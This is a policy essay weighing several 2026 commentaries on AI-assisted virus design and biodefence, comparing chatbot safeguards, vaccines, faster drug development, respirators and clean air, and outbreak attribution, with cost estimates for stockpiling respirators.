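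He expects safeguards on chatbots, or slowing their development, to help less than they would in cybersecurity, because the most important AI tools for designing biological molecules are not chatbots. *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026), the episode notes for an interview, summarises his complaint that much of the safety debate is aimed at the wrong targets.

Kaelber is probably right about skilled users, who can run specialised tools themselves. His argument is less convincing for novices, who may need a chatbot to explain both the tools and the laboratory work. Newer AI agents can also operate design tools for the user, so a safeguard on the agent could matter even if the agent doesn't do the designing. But developers have released many design tools for anyone to download, and no company can withdraw those.

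In *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, Esvelt (2026) rejects the idea that medicine will protect us. He accepts that vaccines are the best defence against ordinary infectious disease, but argues that defences that work against "blind evolution" will fail against a competent attacker who can see them and design around them. Kaelber's account gives this some support, since he thinks AI can already help people alter viruses so that existing drugs no longer work.

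Esvelt points to the Soviet programme, where defectors say scientists tried to make bacteria that antibiotics couldn't treat. He also discusses a plague researcher who died in the Russian city of Irkutsk in the autumn of 2026, after which the authorities reportedly quarantined hospitals. Esvelt sees a "nontrivial chance" that an engineered agent was responsible. He also lists inaccurate reporting, a serious safety failure and some other pathogen as possible explanations, so the case is weak evidence about what modern programmes can do. The Soviet history is better evidence that a state might try to defeat medical defences.

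His argument applies mainly to states and expert groups. A novice who struggles to produce a known virus is unlikely to redesign it to defeat a vaccine. If most of the near-term danger comes from known viruses, Kaelber's priority is sensible, and it would save many lives in natural pandemics even if no attack came. If the main danger is instead a capable state programme, existing vaccines and drugs could fail in an attack.

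One possible answer is faster medicine. An article in Lawfare calls for the ability to design a treatment in days and manufacture it in weeks. Esvelt has doubted that this would be enough for the fastest pandemics. He told Asterisk that a virus spreading quickly through air travel would move too fast to control unless 100 million vaccine doses were ready. Faster treatment would still help against slower outbreaks, which are more common.

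Physical barriers avoid much of the problem, because a filter that stops airborne particles works much the same whatever virus they carry. RAND analysed three severe scenarios and proposed respirators, cleaner air, protected zones and detection systems that don't have to be set up for a specific pathogen. It thinks individual governments, and possibly philanthropists, could afford these targeted investments.

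The costs look manageable. *The Four Pillars* favours reusable rubber half-face respirators, which cost about $20 to $80 each and protect the wearer roughly ten times as well as disposable N95 masks. Buying one for each of 30 million essential workers would cost between $600 million and $2.4 billion. Governments would have to buy and distribute them in advance, and people would have to wear them properly. The experience of COVID-19 suggests this is far from certain. Respirators don't protect against diseases that spread through food, water or insects.

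Clean air and respirators therefore address Esvelt's objection to vaccines and still serve Kaelber's aim of preparing for every source at once. They don't fully address the concern of Nabi (2026), who thinks, in *Biodefense Blind Spot*, that Washington confuses pandemics with bioweapons. Vaccines and filters can't show investigators whether an outbreak was an attack, which they would need to know to find the attackers and prevent another.

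In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon. Acting early risks spending money on a threat that never arrives. That risk is small for ventilation and disease surveillance, which would also help against seasonal influenza. It is larger for safeguards that slow legitimate research, so it makes more sense to start with cheap measures there and tighten them if trials show that AI is helping people much more than it did in 2025.
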